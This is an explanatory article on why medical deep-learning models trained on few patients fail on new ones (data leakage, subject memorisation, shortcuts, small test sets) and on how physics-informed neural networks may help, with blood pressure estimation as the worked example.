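# Medical deep learning from few patients: failure on new patients, and whether physics-based training helps

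## Why a model trained on few patients can fail on the next one

Deep learning builds a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Researchers have fitted these programs, called neural networks, to X-rays, brain scans, heart traces and smartwatch signals. The aim is usually to predict a diagnosis, or a quantity such as blood pressure, that doctors otherwise obtain by slower or more invasive means. Many of these models perform well in the paper that introduces them but poorly on people outside the study. Often a model is trained on many thousands of examples from only a few dozen people. One proposed remedy is to build known physical laws, such as the equations of blood flow, into the fitting, so that the model depends less on examples. How much this can help depends on why the model fails, and it can fail for several separate reasons.

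### Fitting a network, and the price of labels

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. It takes in a measurement, such as ten seconds of signal from a light sensor on a fingertip, and outputs a prediction, such as a blood pressure. To fit it, a researcher needs examples for which the right answer, called the label, is already known. A training program compares each prediction with its label and computes the size of the error as a single number, the loss. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of these steps, the predictions agree closely with the training labels. This procedure does not distinguish a pattern that holds for everybody from one that holds only for the people in the training set, because both lower the loss.

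Medical signals are easier to record than to label. For continuous blood pressure, the reference label comes from an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery connected to a pressure sensor, which doctors rarely have reason to put into a healthy person. *PulseDB* (Wang, Mohseni and colleagues, 2023) was the largest cleaned collection of such data at the time. It contains 5,245,454 ten-second segments, each with its reference pressure, from 5,361 patients in intensive care or surgery at one hospital in Boston and another in Seoul. That is nearly a thousand segments per patient, but none from the generally healthy people who might buy a smartwatch to monitor their health.

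Diagnosing patients takes experts' time. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) used scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), with Alzheimer's disease labels from a panel of dementia specialists who drew on neurological examinations, cognitive tests, medical histories and blood tests. In brain imaging, *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) notes that privacy concerns and institutional policies also hinder the pooling of labelled scans. Rare diseases have few patients to begin with.

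To get more training examples from a few patients, researchers cut an EEG of several minutes into segments of a few seconds, or a three-dimensional scan into flat slices, and treat each piece as a separate example. This increases the number of examples but not the number of patients.

### Counting people instead of heartbeats

Statisticians have a measure of how much repeated measurements are worth, the effective sample size. Suppose each of $N$ people gives $m$ measurements, all with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two measurements from the same person have correlation $\rho$. The average over all $Nm$ measurements then has variance $\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]/(Nm)$. Independent measurements would give $\sigma^2/(Nm)$. Asking how many independent measurements would pin down the average equally well yields

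$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N\,m}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between people (Wang and Harhay, 2021, *A comparative study of R functions for clustered data analysis*). If people differ a lot from one another while each person's readings hardly change, $\rho$ is close to 1.

With 15 volunteers, 800 heartbeats from each, and $\rho = 0.8$, the formula gives $12{,}000 / (1 + 799 \times 0.8) \approx 18.7$, so the 12,000 heartbeats are equivalent to about 19 independent observations. Ten heartbeats from each volunteer would have given 18.3, so the other 790 per person add less than half an observation in total. Recording more heartbeats from the same volunteers cannot raise the number above $N/\rho = 18.75$, but adding 15 more volunteers would double it.

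Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, work through a similar case (600 EEG segments from 30 people, $\rho = 0.6$, about 48 effective observations). They caution that the formula assumes everyone contributes roughly the same number of measurements and that there is only one level of grouping, whereas patients are often also grouped within hospitals. They also warn that $\rho$ is rarely known precisely and can differ from person to person, and they advise using the number of people as the main sample size.

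The formula describes the precision of an average, but a network has to learn a relationship, for which 19 observations may be too few or, if the relationship is simple, enough. For a model that has to follow the rise and fall of pressure within one person, the repeated beats carry information that the formula discounts. The formula also does not account for who the 15 volunteers were.

### What goes wrong on the new patient

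A model trained on few patients can learn to recognise the people instead of the disease, and this is the failure most specific to small groups. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A program fitted to many recordings of these four can sort them perfectly by memorising their speeds, but those speeds give it no basis for diagnosing a fifth person who walks at 0.5. Real movement data can also be enough to tell people apart. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (2021), classifiers trained to identify the participant from such data were always correct. Training on more people helps because memorising hundreds of individuals is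 harder than memorising twenty, so a pattern they share becomes easier to fit than the individuals.

A network can also learn a shortcut, a feature that happens to go with the label, including features of the clinic. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) gives examples. One algorithm was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. A hip fracture detector used the scanner model and whether the scan was marked "urgent", and a pneumonia detector had learned to recognize portable X-ray machines. More patients from the same hospital would only make such links look more reliable. Exposing them takes data from a place where they do not hold, so researchers emphasize external validation, a test on data from another hospital, device or study.

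Public collections combined from several sources are especially prone to this. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026) examined a widely used set of brain tumour scans in which the training images of glioma, one tumour type, came from a single source and almost all the tumour-free images came from another. Models trained on it tended to misclassify gliomas from a different source as another tumour type or as no tumour. The models probably learned to recognise the source of an image instead of the tumour, but this isn't proven, because the tumours themselves may also have differed between sources.

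A model can also fail on a patient outside the range of its training set, such as one who is older, sicker or has a higher blood pressure than anyone in the data. A network often interpolates well between its training examples, but beyond them its output depends on how the fitted formula happens to behave there. Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) note in *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram* that models tend to predict close to the middle of the distribution, so their errors are largest for very high and very low pressures, which matter most to a doctor. Adding patients fixes this only if they come from the missing range. A physical law is most obviously appealing here, because it holds for an eighty-year-old as well as for a student.

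Finally, the input may not contain enough information to determine the answer. Blood pressure depends on the volume and thickness of the blood and the stiffness of the vessels, but the light sensor in a watch registers only changes in blood volume under the skin, so two people can give nearly the same signal at different pressures. Mehta and colleagues tried to measure this problem, using heart rate from the same sensor as a comparison. Their multi-valued mapping factor, which rises when near-identical signals have different answers, was 33.2% for blood pressure and 0.75% for heart rate. Mutual information, which measures how far the signal narrows down the answer, was 9.8% for blood pressure and 87.7% for heart rate. Training on more patients doesn't solve this. The model needs other information about the individual, usually from calibration, which adjusts it with a few reference readings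 from that person. This is why calibrated blood pressure models score much better than uncalibrated ones.

### Two ways of dividing the data

Whether researchers notice any of these failures depends on how they test the model. They usually set part of the data aside, fit the model to the rest, and measure its error on the part set aside. When each person has several measurements, a record-level split assigns the measurements at random, so some of a person's heartbeats or slices end up in the training set and others in the test set. A patient-level split puts all of a person's measurements in the same set.

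With a record-level split, a network can get a perfect score by memorising the people in its training data. In the walking-speed example, such a network would score 100%, compared with roughly 50% if each person were new to it. This is a form of data leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the model during training and makes the results look too good. The right split depends on the intended use. If a device will follow one person over months and has reference readings from that person, Saeb and colleagues hold that it is valid to train a model on earlier records and use it on later ones. If the device is meant for people the model has never seen, only a patient-level split tests it under those conditions.

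Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, tested how much of a record-level score reflects disease. They took smartphone recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease and shuffled the diagnoses among the people, keeping all of one person's recordings under one label, so that there was no disease signal left to learn. They then trained and tested with a record-level split and measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random control, which is 0.5 for guessing. With voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled labels still gave an AUC of about 0.95. The score with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so there was little or no sign that the classifier had learned anything about Parkinson's. The shuffled scores fell as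 the number of people rose to 42 and then 240, which is the best direct evidence that this failure lessens with more people.

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Max Little replied to Saeb and colleagues that patient-level splitting leaves an important problem unfixed. Defenders of record-level splits have argued that when people differ greatly, holding out whole people deprives the model of part of the pattern and inflates the error. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did find such under-fitting in their own data, and their solution was to recruit more people. Under-fitting may help explain why patient-level scores are low, but it does little to justify record-level scores. A model that lacks part of the pattern will fail on the next patient too, and under-fitting cannot explain an AUC of 0.95 on shuffled labels.

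Splitting the data by patient is also not enough if the test patients have already influenced the model in another way. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, selecting the most promising features from the whole dataset before dividing it gave 93.3% accuracy on data with no real signal. When they selected features using only the training portion, accuracy dropped to 51.7%, about chance level. Even scaling all measurements by an average that includes the test patients gives the model a little information about them. Strictly, then, a patient is unseen only if none of their data, labelled or unlabelled, was used in training.

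### How much record-level splits inflate results

Several groups have run the same model on the same data under both kinds of split.

Saeb and colleagues applied a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, to 10,299 records from phone motion sensors carried by 30 people doing six everyday activities. Under a record-level split, the error was about 2% with data from only two people and stayed there as they added more. Under a patient-level split, the error fell from 27% with two people to between 7% and 9% with 30, as it should when a model learns from more people.

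Yagis and colleagues trained three networks on two-dimensional slices of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) brain scans to tell patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, using groups of 200 people and groups of 34. They then randomly assigned diagnoses to 200 of the people and repeated the experiments. Brookshire and colleagues used two unaltered network designs from earlier EEG papers, one to detect Alzheimer's disease and the other to detect epileptic seizures. Two years later, Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, repeated the comparison with a random forest on children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and adults with Parkinson's disease.

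| Study | Task | People | Accuracy, record-level split | Accuracy, patient-level split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues | Six activities, phone sensors | 30 | about 98% | 91–93% |
| Yagis and colleagues | Alzheimer's, MRI | 200 | 94–99% | 66–69% |
| Yagis and colleagues | Alzheimer's, MRI | 34 | 99% | 54–57% |
| Yagis and colleagues | Parkinson's, MRI | 200 | 94–96% | 47–48% |
| Yagis and colleagues | Random diagnoses, MRI | 200 | 94–96% | 49–53% |
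| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's, EEG | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Seizures, EEG | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Aggul | ADHD, EEG | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's, EEG | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |

Guessing gives 50% in every row except the first. Aggul's figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on ill and healthy people. Ranges cover the three networks, except in the first row, where they cover different numbers of people in the training set.

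The strongest evidence is the row with random diagnoses, where the record-level split gave about 95% accuracy even though there was nothing to find. In the Alzheimer's rows, using fewer people lowered the score without leakage and slightly raised the score with leakage, so a smaller study could look better. Removing the leakage lowered the score less for seizure detection than for any of the diagnoses. Brookshire and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that each patient's recording contains both seizure and non-seizure stretches, so a network can't get the answer by memorising the person. It may still fit what a seizure looks like in that one person.

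Yagis and colleagues concede that their networks overfitted badly under the patient-level split and that better-tuned ones might have narrowed the gap. On the ADHD data, Aggul's own neural networks did better than the random forest, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 73% on held-out children. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026) reports 72.7% for a compact network on the same 121 children. So the data do contain some signal, though these accuracies are well short of 96%. The inflation is not always this large. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* found that 79% of the test images in its brain tumour collection had a copy in the training set, often mirrored or rotated, but grouping the images by patient lowered accuracy by only 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points. Perhaps a network gains less from recognising the patient when the tumour is visible in the slice.

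Record-level splits are common. Saeb and colleagues found them in 28 of 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical prediction. Those 28 papers reported a median error of 5.6%, against 13% for the others, and were cited about as often. Brookshire and colleagues reviewed 63 EEG papers and could confirm that 17 had avoided the problem. More recent audits also found frequent problems. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (2025) found that two of 44 deep-learning studies met all three of its criteria for credible reporting. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (2026) identified faulty splits in 41 of 95 articles and feature selection on the whole dataset in 34, with some articles doing both. The median best accuracy was 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without. This comparison mixes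 datasets and methods, so it is weaker evidence than the paired experiments, but it agrees with them. In dental X-rays, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026) could confirm patient-level splitting in four of 16 publications.

By contrast, the 2026 review *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. Practice may well have improved in parts of brain imaging, but the rating relies on how the papers described their data splits, and some leaks can be found only in the code. For example, Yagis and colleagues confirmed a leak from the code published with an Alzheimer's paper that had claimed 96% accuracy.

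### What a handful of test patients can prove

A flawless patient-level split still leaves the question of how many patients were on the test side. Suppose a model succeeds, by whatever standard its makers chose, on all six of its unseen patients. If its true failure rate is $\pi$, the chance of six successes in a row is $(1-\pi)^6$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, treat the same problem for small drug trials in which nobody suffers a side effect. They take as the upper limit the value of $\pi$ at which such a run would have only a probability $\alpha$, usually 5%:

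$$\pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 6$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this limit is 0.39. A model that fails on 39% of patients would have no failures in a six-patient test one time in twenty, so the test cannot rule out that failure rate at 95% confidence. With ten patients and no failures, the limit is 26%. Getting it below 10% takes 29 patients without a failure, and getting it below 5% takes 59.

More measurements from the six patients do not help, because they do little to raise the effective sample size. Aggul's best ADHD network used 15,014 segments from 121 children, but the 95% interval for its balanced accuracy still ran from 66% to 80%, because he computed it by resampling the children and not the segments. Accuracy on a small test set also depends a good deal on which patients are in it. In a teaching example by Baygin and colleagues, 20 random test sets of 18 cases gave accuracies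 from 77.8% to 94.4%. If a set contains only one ill person, a model can miss that person and still score 94.4%.

This assumes that the test patients are a random sample of the people the model will be used on. Six patients from the ward that supplied the training data are not a random sample, and the failure rate for patients from elsewhere could be higher than 39%. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation's standard for blood pressure devices requires at least 85 people in the test set. If the model failed on none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3.5%. Wang, Mohseni and colleagues list 17 deep-learning studies of blood pressure, two of which used data from 39 and 48 people for training and testing combined.

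## How physical laws are built into training

Between two heartbeats the valve at the heart's outlet is shut. No blood enters the arteries, but blood keeps draining from them into smaller vessels, so the pressure falls until the next beat. A simple model treats the arteries as one elastic balloon that empties through a narrow outlet. The outflow equals the pressure $P$ divided by the outlet's resistance $R$, and the compliance $C$ is the volume the balloon loses for each unit of pressure. Together these give an equation for how fast the pressure falls, and its solution:

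$$\frac{dP}{dt} = -\frac{P}{RC}, \qquad P(t) = P_0\,e^{-t/RC}.$$

The equation on the left is a governing equation, a mathematical law that researchers assume the quantity of interest obeys.

If two people both start at a pressure of $P_0 = 100$ mmHg, after 0.6 seconds the one with $RC = 1.5$ s is at 67 mmHg and the one with $RC = 2.0$ s is at 74 mmHg. Both obey the law exactly. $RC$ is a patient-specific parameter, a constant in the equation that differs between people, and its value for a particular patient has to come from a source other than the law.

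A neural network is unnecessary when an equation's solution can be written as a short formula. There is usually no such formula for blood flow in a branching artery or the spread of a tumour, but the same question about the patient's constants comes up.

### The objective of a physics-informed network

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a neural network trained to fit data and also to satisfy a governing equation. For the falling pressure, the network takes the time $t$ and outputs an estimate $\hat P(t)$. Moving everything in the equation to one side gives the residual,

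$$r(t) = \frac{d\hat P}{dt} + \frac{\hat P}{RC},$$

which is zero wherever the network's curve obeys the law. The training program computes the residual at many times, known as collocation points. No measurement is necessary at these points. The average of the squared residuals is the physics loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{phys}} = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f} r(t_i)^2.$$

The full objective, as Laxmi, Yadav and Jagtap (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning in Oncology*, write it, is a weighted sum of four losses:

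$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{phys}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{start}} + \lambda_e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary error on the labels. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{start}}$ penalises a wrong initial condition, here any starting pressure other than 100 mmHg. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}}$ penalises violations of boundary conditions at the edges of a region, such as the rule that blood touching a vessel wall moves with the wall. The pressure example has no edges in space, so this term drops out. The four $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts. *Physics-informed neural networks for physiological signal processing and modeling* (Zhao, Fattahi and Hu, 2025) reviewed more than 40 studies and found that most leave all the weights at one. Some studies add a term that makes the predictions agree where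 arteries branch.

The initial condition is essential because a flat line at zero pressure satisfies $dP/dt = -P/RC$ and therefore has zero physics loss.

Computing the residual requires $d\hat P/dt$, the slope of the network's output with respect to its input. The program calculates this slope by automatic differentiation. A network is a long chain of simple operations with known derivatives, which are multiplied together using the chain rule. For example, a tiny network with one hidden unit computes $\hat P(t) = a\tanh(wt+b) + c$. The inner step $wt+b$ contributes a factor $w$, the tanh contributes $1-\tanh^2(wt+b)$, and the last step contributes $a$, so the slope is $a\,w\,[1-\tanh^2(wt+b)]$. The software does this for networks of any size, and the result is exact up to rounding. Ordinary training already uses the same procedure to find how the loss changes with each weight, so a PINN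 needs only a few extra lines of code.

If $RC$ is unknown, the program can adjust it along with the weights. The same software can therefore handle both forward problems, which calculate the measurement that a given state of the body would produce, and inverse problems, which work back from measurements to the state or parameters.

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis set out the method in two 2017 preprints. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* covers solving equations, and *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* covers finding their unknown constants. Most papers cite the journal version, *Physics-informed neural networks* (2018), usually with the date 2019. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to work by Dissanayake and Phan-Thien in 1994, while *A Comprehensive Analysis of PINNs* (Sophiya, Maleki and colleagues, 2025) credits Lagaris and colleagues. By 2017, faster computers and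 convenient software for automatic differentiation had made the approach practical for deep networks.

The best-known demonstration in Part I uses Burgers' equation, a simplified equation of fluid motion whose solution develops a sharp front. Raissi and colleagues trained a network with 3,021 weights on 100 labels, all at the starting time or the edges, and 10,000 collocation points inside. Training took about a minute on one graphics card, and the network's error over the whole solution was 0.067%. They presented the method as suited to systems where collecting data is prohibitively expensive, and much of medicine fits that description.

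### Four places to put the law

A physics loss penalises the network for breaking a physical law, but the network may still break it a little if that improves the fit to the labels. The approach also works for networks that process images, where Laxmi and colleagues describe computing the derivatives with small fixed filters that compare neighbouring pixels. "Physics-based" constraints vary widely in strength. A loss built on a Taylor expansion, which approximates any smooth function near a known point, is a much weaker constraint than an equation of blood flow.

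Researchers can instead build a known calculation into the network as a step with no adjustable weights. Water neither appears nor disappears as it flows, so predicted velocities should conserve mass. In Part II, Raissi and colleagues had the network output an auxiliary function and computed both velocity components as derivatives of it, chosen so that mass is conserved whatever the weights are. In MRI, the fixed calculation is the known relation between an image and the scanner's raw signal.

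Researchers can also build the law into the training data. They solve the pressure equation for thousands of plausible values of $P_0$ and $RC$, add noise, and train an ordinary network on the results, as several groups have done with simulated arteries. The labels take almost no effort to produce and can include quantities that no doctor could measure in a living person. However, the network learns the law only over the simulated range. If $RC$ ran from 1.0 to 2.5 s in the simulated people, a patient at 3.0 s is out of range.

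Finally, a network can output the parameters of an equation instead of the final result. For example, it might estimate $P_0$ and $RC$ from a wrist sensor's signal, and the formula then gives the pressure. Every curve is a smooth, physically valid decay even when the parameters are wrong, which can be misleading. If the network outputs an $RC$ of 1.5 s for a person whose true value is 2.0 s, the computed pressure is 7 mmHg too low after 0.6 seconds.

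### A network for one patient or for everyone

The PINN in the pressure example has time as its only input, so after training on one patient's readings it represents only that patient's pressure curve. Each new patient must supply readings, and the researcher must train the network again on them. Because a trained network is never used on a new person, memorising the training patients is not a danger, and a patient-level split does not apply. The sensible test is whether it predicts readings held back from the same patient.

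A network shared by many patients takes each person's signal as input and uses the same weights for everyone, including people it has never seen. A physics loss helps less here than it may appear to, because the pressure equation links $P$ to $RC$ but does not link $RC$ to the light signal at the wrist. The network has to learn that second link from the patients in the training set, and 15 patients give it 15 values of $RC$ to learn from.

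A physics loss needs no labels, so researchers can also apply it to unlabelled recordings. However, a patient whose recordings they use this way no longer counts as unseen.

Neural operators are shared networks that turn a whole function into another function, whereas an ordinary network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. For example, if the resistance changes during the beat, $R$ becomes a curve $R(t)$. A neural operator could take any such curve, within the range it was trained on, and output the matching pressure curve. DeepONet, a widely used design, has one sub-network that encodes the input function and another that encodes the time or place at which the user wants the answer. Training can use simulated solutions, a physics loss, or both. Laxmi and colleagues say that a physics-informed operator represents a whole family of solutions, while a PINN fits one instance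 of an equation.

The gain is mostly speed, since a trained operator handles a new case in a single pass. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Biomedical Science and Engineering* (Ahmadi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an operator that takes the initial condition of the wall of the aorta, the body's largest artery, and predicts the later growth of an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in it. An operator can replace the equation solver, but its inputs must still be measured, which in the pressure example means the patient's own $R(t)$ and $C$.

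### What a few labels add

There are two reasons to expect a law to reduce the need for labels. The first is that it rules out most of the functions a network could otherwise fit. Knowing only that the pressure starts at 100 mmHg, a network could draw any curve from that point. Once it has to obey the equation, a single number is left open, and one label settles it. If an arterial line shows 70 mmHg at 0.6 s, then

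$$RC = \frac{0.6}{\ln(100/70)} \approx 1.68 \text{ s},$$

and the pressure at every other moment follows, for example 84 mmHg at 0.3 s. Without the equation, a network would need labels all along the curve. If the starting pressure is unknown too, two readings are enough. A label from the new patient used in this way is a calibration, and the law is what lets one or two readings go so far.

The time at which the label is taken also matters. If the true $RC$ is 2.0 s and a reading can be off by 2 mmHg either way, a reading at 0.6 s puts $RC$ between 1.8 and 2.2 s. A reading at 0.1 s, when the pressure has hardly dropped, puts it anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4 s. Part II reports the same effect in a harder problem, in which Raissi and colleagues estimated the two constants in Burgers' equation from two snapshots of the solution with 10% noise. The error in the viscosity constant was 84% when the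 snapshots were 0.2 time units apart and 1.6% when they were 0.8 apart.

The second reason is that collocation points need no labels. Bai, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising physics-guided deep learning to overcome data scarcity*, point out that the correct answer at each point is already known, because the residual there should be zero. The Burgers demonstration used 100 such points for every label.

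Bai and colleagues argue that physical laws can help models generalise to new patients. That may be true, but their medical examples mostly address a different problem, such as reconstructing the flow inside a microaneurysm from images of it. In that example, the law is used to estimate unmeasured quantities in a system that has already been observed. Ten thousand collocation points inside one patient's artery give no information about how arteries differ between patients, much as 800 heartbeats from one volunteer add little to the effective sample size.

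Labels can be necessary even when the equation and its constants are fully known. *Finite Volume-Informed Neural Network Framework for 2D Shallow Water Equations* (2026) reports a network trained only on the equations and boundary conditions, whose solution collapsed to water of nearly uniform depth that barely moved. That solution nearly satisfies the equations at the roughly 100,000 collocation points in the interior and is clearly wrong only at a few places on the boundary. Adding data from inside the region made the training signal towards the right solution about 44 times stronger. The flat line at zero pressure is a simpler case of the same problem, because it obeys the law everywhere and misses only the starting value.

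### When training settles on the wrong answer

Many PINNs fail on equations that can be solved by hand in a few lines. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested the convection equation, which describes a shape moving at a constant speed $\beta$. The standard PINN did well at low speeds, but above $\beta = 10$ its error was almost 100%, averaged over at least ten runs. For an equation combining a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error reached 93%. The networks were large enough to represent the right answer, but the physics loss made the objective so irregular that training could not find it. Lowering the weight on the physics loss made training easier, but the resulting solutions violated the physical law.

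The weights on the data loss and the physics loss can determine the result. In *On the Pareto Front of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rohrhofer, Posch and Geiger (2021) trained the same network on the cooling of a rod. They weighted the two losses equally and changed only the rod's length and how well it conducts heat.

| Thermal diffusivity | Rod length 0.2 | Rod length 1 | Rod length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
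| 1 | about 36% error | under 0.015% | under 0.015% |
| 0.04 | 0.04% | 0.007% | about 81% error |

The physics is the same in all six cases, and rescaling the units turns any of them into any other, but the balance between the two losses differs. At a diffusivity of 1 and a length of 0.2, putting much more weight on the data repaired the fit. This is a concern when fitting a PINN to patients one at a time, because a patient-specific parameter plays the same role as the diffusivity, so weights that suit one patient may not suit the next. Rohrhofer and colleagues note that researchers usually pick the weights by trial and error, comparing the output with the true solution. This isn't possible for a real patient, because the true solution is unknown.

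One remedy is adaptive weighting, in which the program adjusts the weights as it trains. It compares how strongly each loss term affects the network's updates and raises the weight of terms that have too little effect relative to the others. In Rohrhofer and colleagues' test, this gave good results at all three rod lengths with a diffusivity of 1, but Bai and colleagues write that existing schemes depend on the problem and that a general one is still missing. A simpler step that often helps is to express every quantity relative to a typical size. Krishnapriyan and colleagues instead started with an easy version of the equation, such as one with a low speed, and raised the difficulty during training. This method and a related one, which trained on one short stretch of time after another, cut the error by a factor of 10 to 100.

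Researchers still disagree on the cause. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, computed the residual between the collocation points as well as at them. In the failed runs, it was small at the points and large in between, so the networks had memorised their collocation points, much as a classifier trained on few people memorises the people. One network solved a wave equation with 10,201 points but failed with 144. After they added a penalty that keeps the residual flat around each point, the same network succeeded with 144 points. Their test is easy to repeat because checking the residual at fresh points requires neither labels nor the true solution.

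Anurag, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *LIGO-PINN*, partly blame the network's starting weights. Another proposed explanation is that standard 32-bit arithmetic is too coarse and makes training stop too early, which 64-bit arithmetic would fix. He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, compared 64-bit arithmetic with a network designed for sequences, trained with an extra loss that makes its predictions for overlapping time periods agree. They ran each combination from the same five random starting points and counted a run as a success if its error was below 5%.

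| Network | Convection, 32-bit | Convection, 64-bit | Reaction, 32-bit | Reaction, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Sequence network | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sequence network with agreement loss | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The counts slightly understate the benefit of 64-bit arithmetic, which cut the standard network's error on the convection problem from 80% or more to 8% or less in four of the five runs. Still, no remedy worked in every case, and on the convection problem even the best combination failed from two of the five starting points. The result of a single PINN run therefore depends partly on luck. There was a hint of this in Part I of the founding work, where Raissi and colleagues, using 40 labels, got an error of 1% with 7,000 collocation points and 46% with 8,000.

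These are all test problems with known answers, partly chosen for being hard, so they don't give a failure rate for medical PINNs. But they show that a low training loss is weak evidence that the answer is right. For the rod of length 5 and diffusivity 0.04, the answer was 81% wrong even though both losses were fairly low. Labeb, Sallam and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Data-Driven* that on simple problems conventional solvers are still orders of magnitude faster and more accurate than PINNs. A PINN fitted to one patient should therefore be compared with a conventional solver whose constants are fitted to the same data, as well as with a network that lacks physics.

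### The wrong law, and constants the data cannot settle

Even if training works perfectly, a law that is too simple can give wrong predictions. The pressure equation assumes that without another heartbeat the pressure would fall to zero. Suppose that in one patient it would instead level off at 30 mmHg, following $P(t) = 30 + 70\,e^{-t/\tau}$ with a time constant $\tau$ of 1.0 s. At 0.6 s the pressure is 68.4 mmHg. Fitting the simple law to this reading gives $RC \approx 1.58$ s, which is 58% higher than the patient's real time constant. The error would go unnoticed between the two beats, because the two curves stay within 1 mmHg of each other. But if the heart skips a beat and the pressure falls until 1.2 s, the simple law predicts 47 mmHg, while the patient's pressure is 51 mmHg.

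The error from a wrong physical law is a bias, so repeating the reading at 0.6 s a thousand times gives the same wrong constant with more confidence. In a purely data-driven model, more data will usually reduce the errors. Lowering the weight on the physics loss lets the labels pull the curve away from the law, but the effect is weak when there are few labels. Another option is to keep the part of the law that researchers trust and have a network learn the rest, which Ahmadi and colleagues call a grey-box model. In the pressure example this would mean $dP/dt = -P/RC + g(P)$, with a small network for the unknown $g$. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar model of the heart's electrical activity, in which a deep-learning component corrects a simplified physical model. Because $g$ has to be learned from data, some of the saving in labels is lost.

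Some constants cannot be determined from the available kind of data, however much of it there is. In the pressure equation, $R$ and $C$ appear only as a product. A person with $R = 1.0$ and $C = 1.5$ (in units where $RC$ is in seconds) therefore has the same pressure curve as a person with $R = 1.5$ and $C = 1.0$, though the second has stiffer arteries and a higher resistance. A PINN trained to estimate both constants will return a pair with the right product, but which pair depends on where training started. Determining $R$ and $C$ separately requires another measurement, such as blood flow.

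The same problem affects pressure. In Part II, Raissi and colleagues reconstructed the pressure around a cylinder in a simulated flow from velocity measurements alone. The pattern was right, but its overall level was arbitrary because the flow equations depend only on differences in pressure. This matters for blood pressure because doctors need to know the level. Velocity scans and the flow equations can show how much the pressure drops along an artery, but calculating the actual pressure requires at least one known absolute value.

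Bayesian PINNs are the usual way to handle this kind of uncertainty. They compute a probability distribution over the weights and constants instead of a single best set, so the user gets a range. The range for $RC$ would be fairly narrow with a reading at 0.6 s and wide with a reading at 0.1 s. The ranges for $R$ and $C$ separately would stay about as wide as the researcher initially assumed. Labeb and colleagues write that biomedical modelling did much to spur these methods, because it depends on estimates for individual patients and on knowing how uncertain they are. A range is much more useful to a doctor than a single number that depends on the random starting point. But the calculation usually takes the governing equation as given, so the range can be narrow and wrong. For the patient whose pressure levels off at 30 mmHg, more readings at 0.6 s would narrow the range around 1.58 s, although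 the real value is 1.0 s.

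## Blood pressure from a light sensor, without physics

Photoplethysmography (PPG) records the pulse with a small light and a light detector. Blood absorbs light, so when a heartbeat pushes more blood into the tissue under the sensor, less light reaches the detector. Garrett, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements*, write the relation as

$$\ln\frac{I_0}{I(t)} = \varepsilon\,c\,\ell(t) + G,$$

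where $I_0$ is the light sent in, $I(t)$ the light detected, $\varepsilon$ and $c$ the absorbing strength and concentration of haemoglobin, $\ell(t)$ the length of the light's path through blood, and $G$ a roughly constant loss from scattering. Arteries widen with each beat, so $\ell$ grows and the detected light drops. Turning this change in volume into a pressure takes the compliance of the arteries, which the sensor does not measure.

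A hospital finger clip shines near-infrared light through the finger, while a watch usually shines green light on the wrist and detects what is reflected back. By some estimates green light penetrates only about 0.6 mm, which is too shallow to reach the main arteries, and researchers still disagree about how the pulse affects the signal. Models trained on data from finger clips may therefore not work on data from watches.

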